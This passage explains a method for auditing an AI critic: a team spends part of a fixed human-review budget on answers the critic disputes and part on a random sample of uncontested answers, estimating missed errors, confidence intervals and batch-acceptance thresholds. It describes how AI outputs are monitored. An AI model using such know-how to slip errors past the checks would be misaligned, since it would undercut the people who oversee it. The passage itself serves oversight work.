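Suppose an AI system has answered 10,000 questions and a team can have humans check 500 of the answers. The team doesn't know that 400 of the 10,000 answers are wrong. It lets an AI critic raise its 200 strongest objections, uses 200 checks on those, and uses the other 300 on a random sample of the answers the critic didn't contest.

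People check the 200 disputed answers and find that 140 are wrong. They also check a random sample of 300 of the 9,800 uncontested answers and find eight wrong, or about 2.7 per cent, which suggests that about 260 of the uncontested answers are wrong. Adding the 140 gives about 400 errors, so the critic seems to have caught about 35 per cent of them, a share that people could not have estimated from the disputed answers alone.

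The estimate is rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 110 to 510 wrong answers among the uncontested ones, which means the critic objects to between about 22 and 55 per cent of wrong answers. The estimate also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half of the errors planted among the answers they check, the eight real errors they found suggest about 16 in the sample and more than 500 among all the uncontested answers. Checking the planted answers also uses up some of the 500 checks.

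The team could divide its budget differently. Suppose that with 500 objections instead of 200, the critic would find another 60 errors:

| Disputed answers checked | Random answers checked | Errors corrected | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 200 | None |
| 200 | 300 | 148 | 2.7% of uncontested answers |
| 0 | 500 | 20 | 4% of all answers |

Keeping 300 checks for the random sample therefore means 52 fewer corrections. That is reasonable for a new system, when nobody knows how good the critic is. Once several batches give similar results, the team could move to checking 400 disputed answers and 100 random ones, and go back to the larger random sample whenever the AI system or the type of question changes.

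The team should decide in advance how many errors in the sample it will tolerate. If it tolerates none, then about 45 per cent of the time it will hold back a batch in which only 0.2 per cent of uncontested answers are wrong. If it tolerates up to three, it will pass that batch more than 99 per cent of the time, and a batch like the one in this example only about 4 per cent of the time. With eight errors, the team holds the batch back and looks at what went wrong. If six of the eight are mistakes in adding up weights, it can have a computer recheck every sum, whether or not the critic objected.
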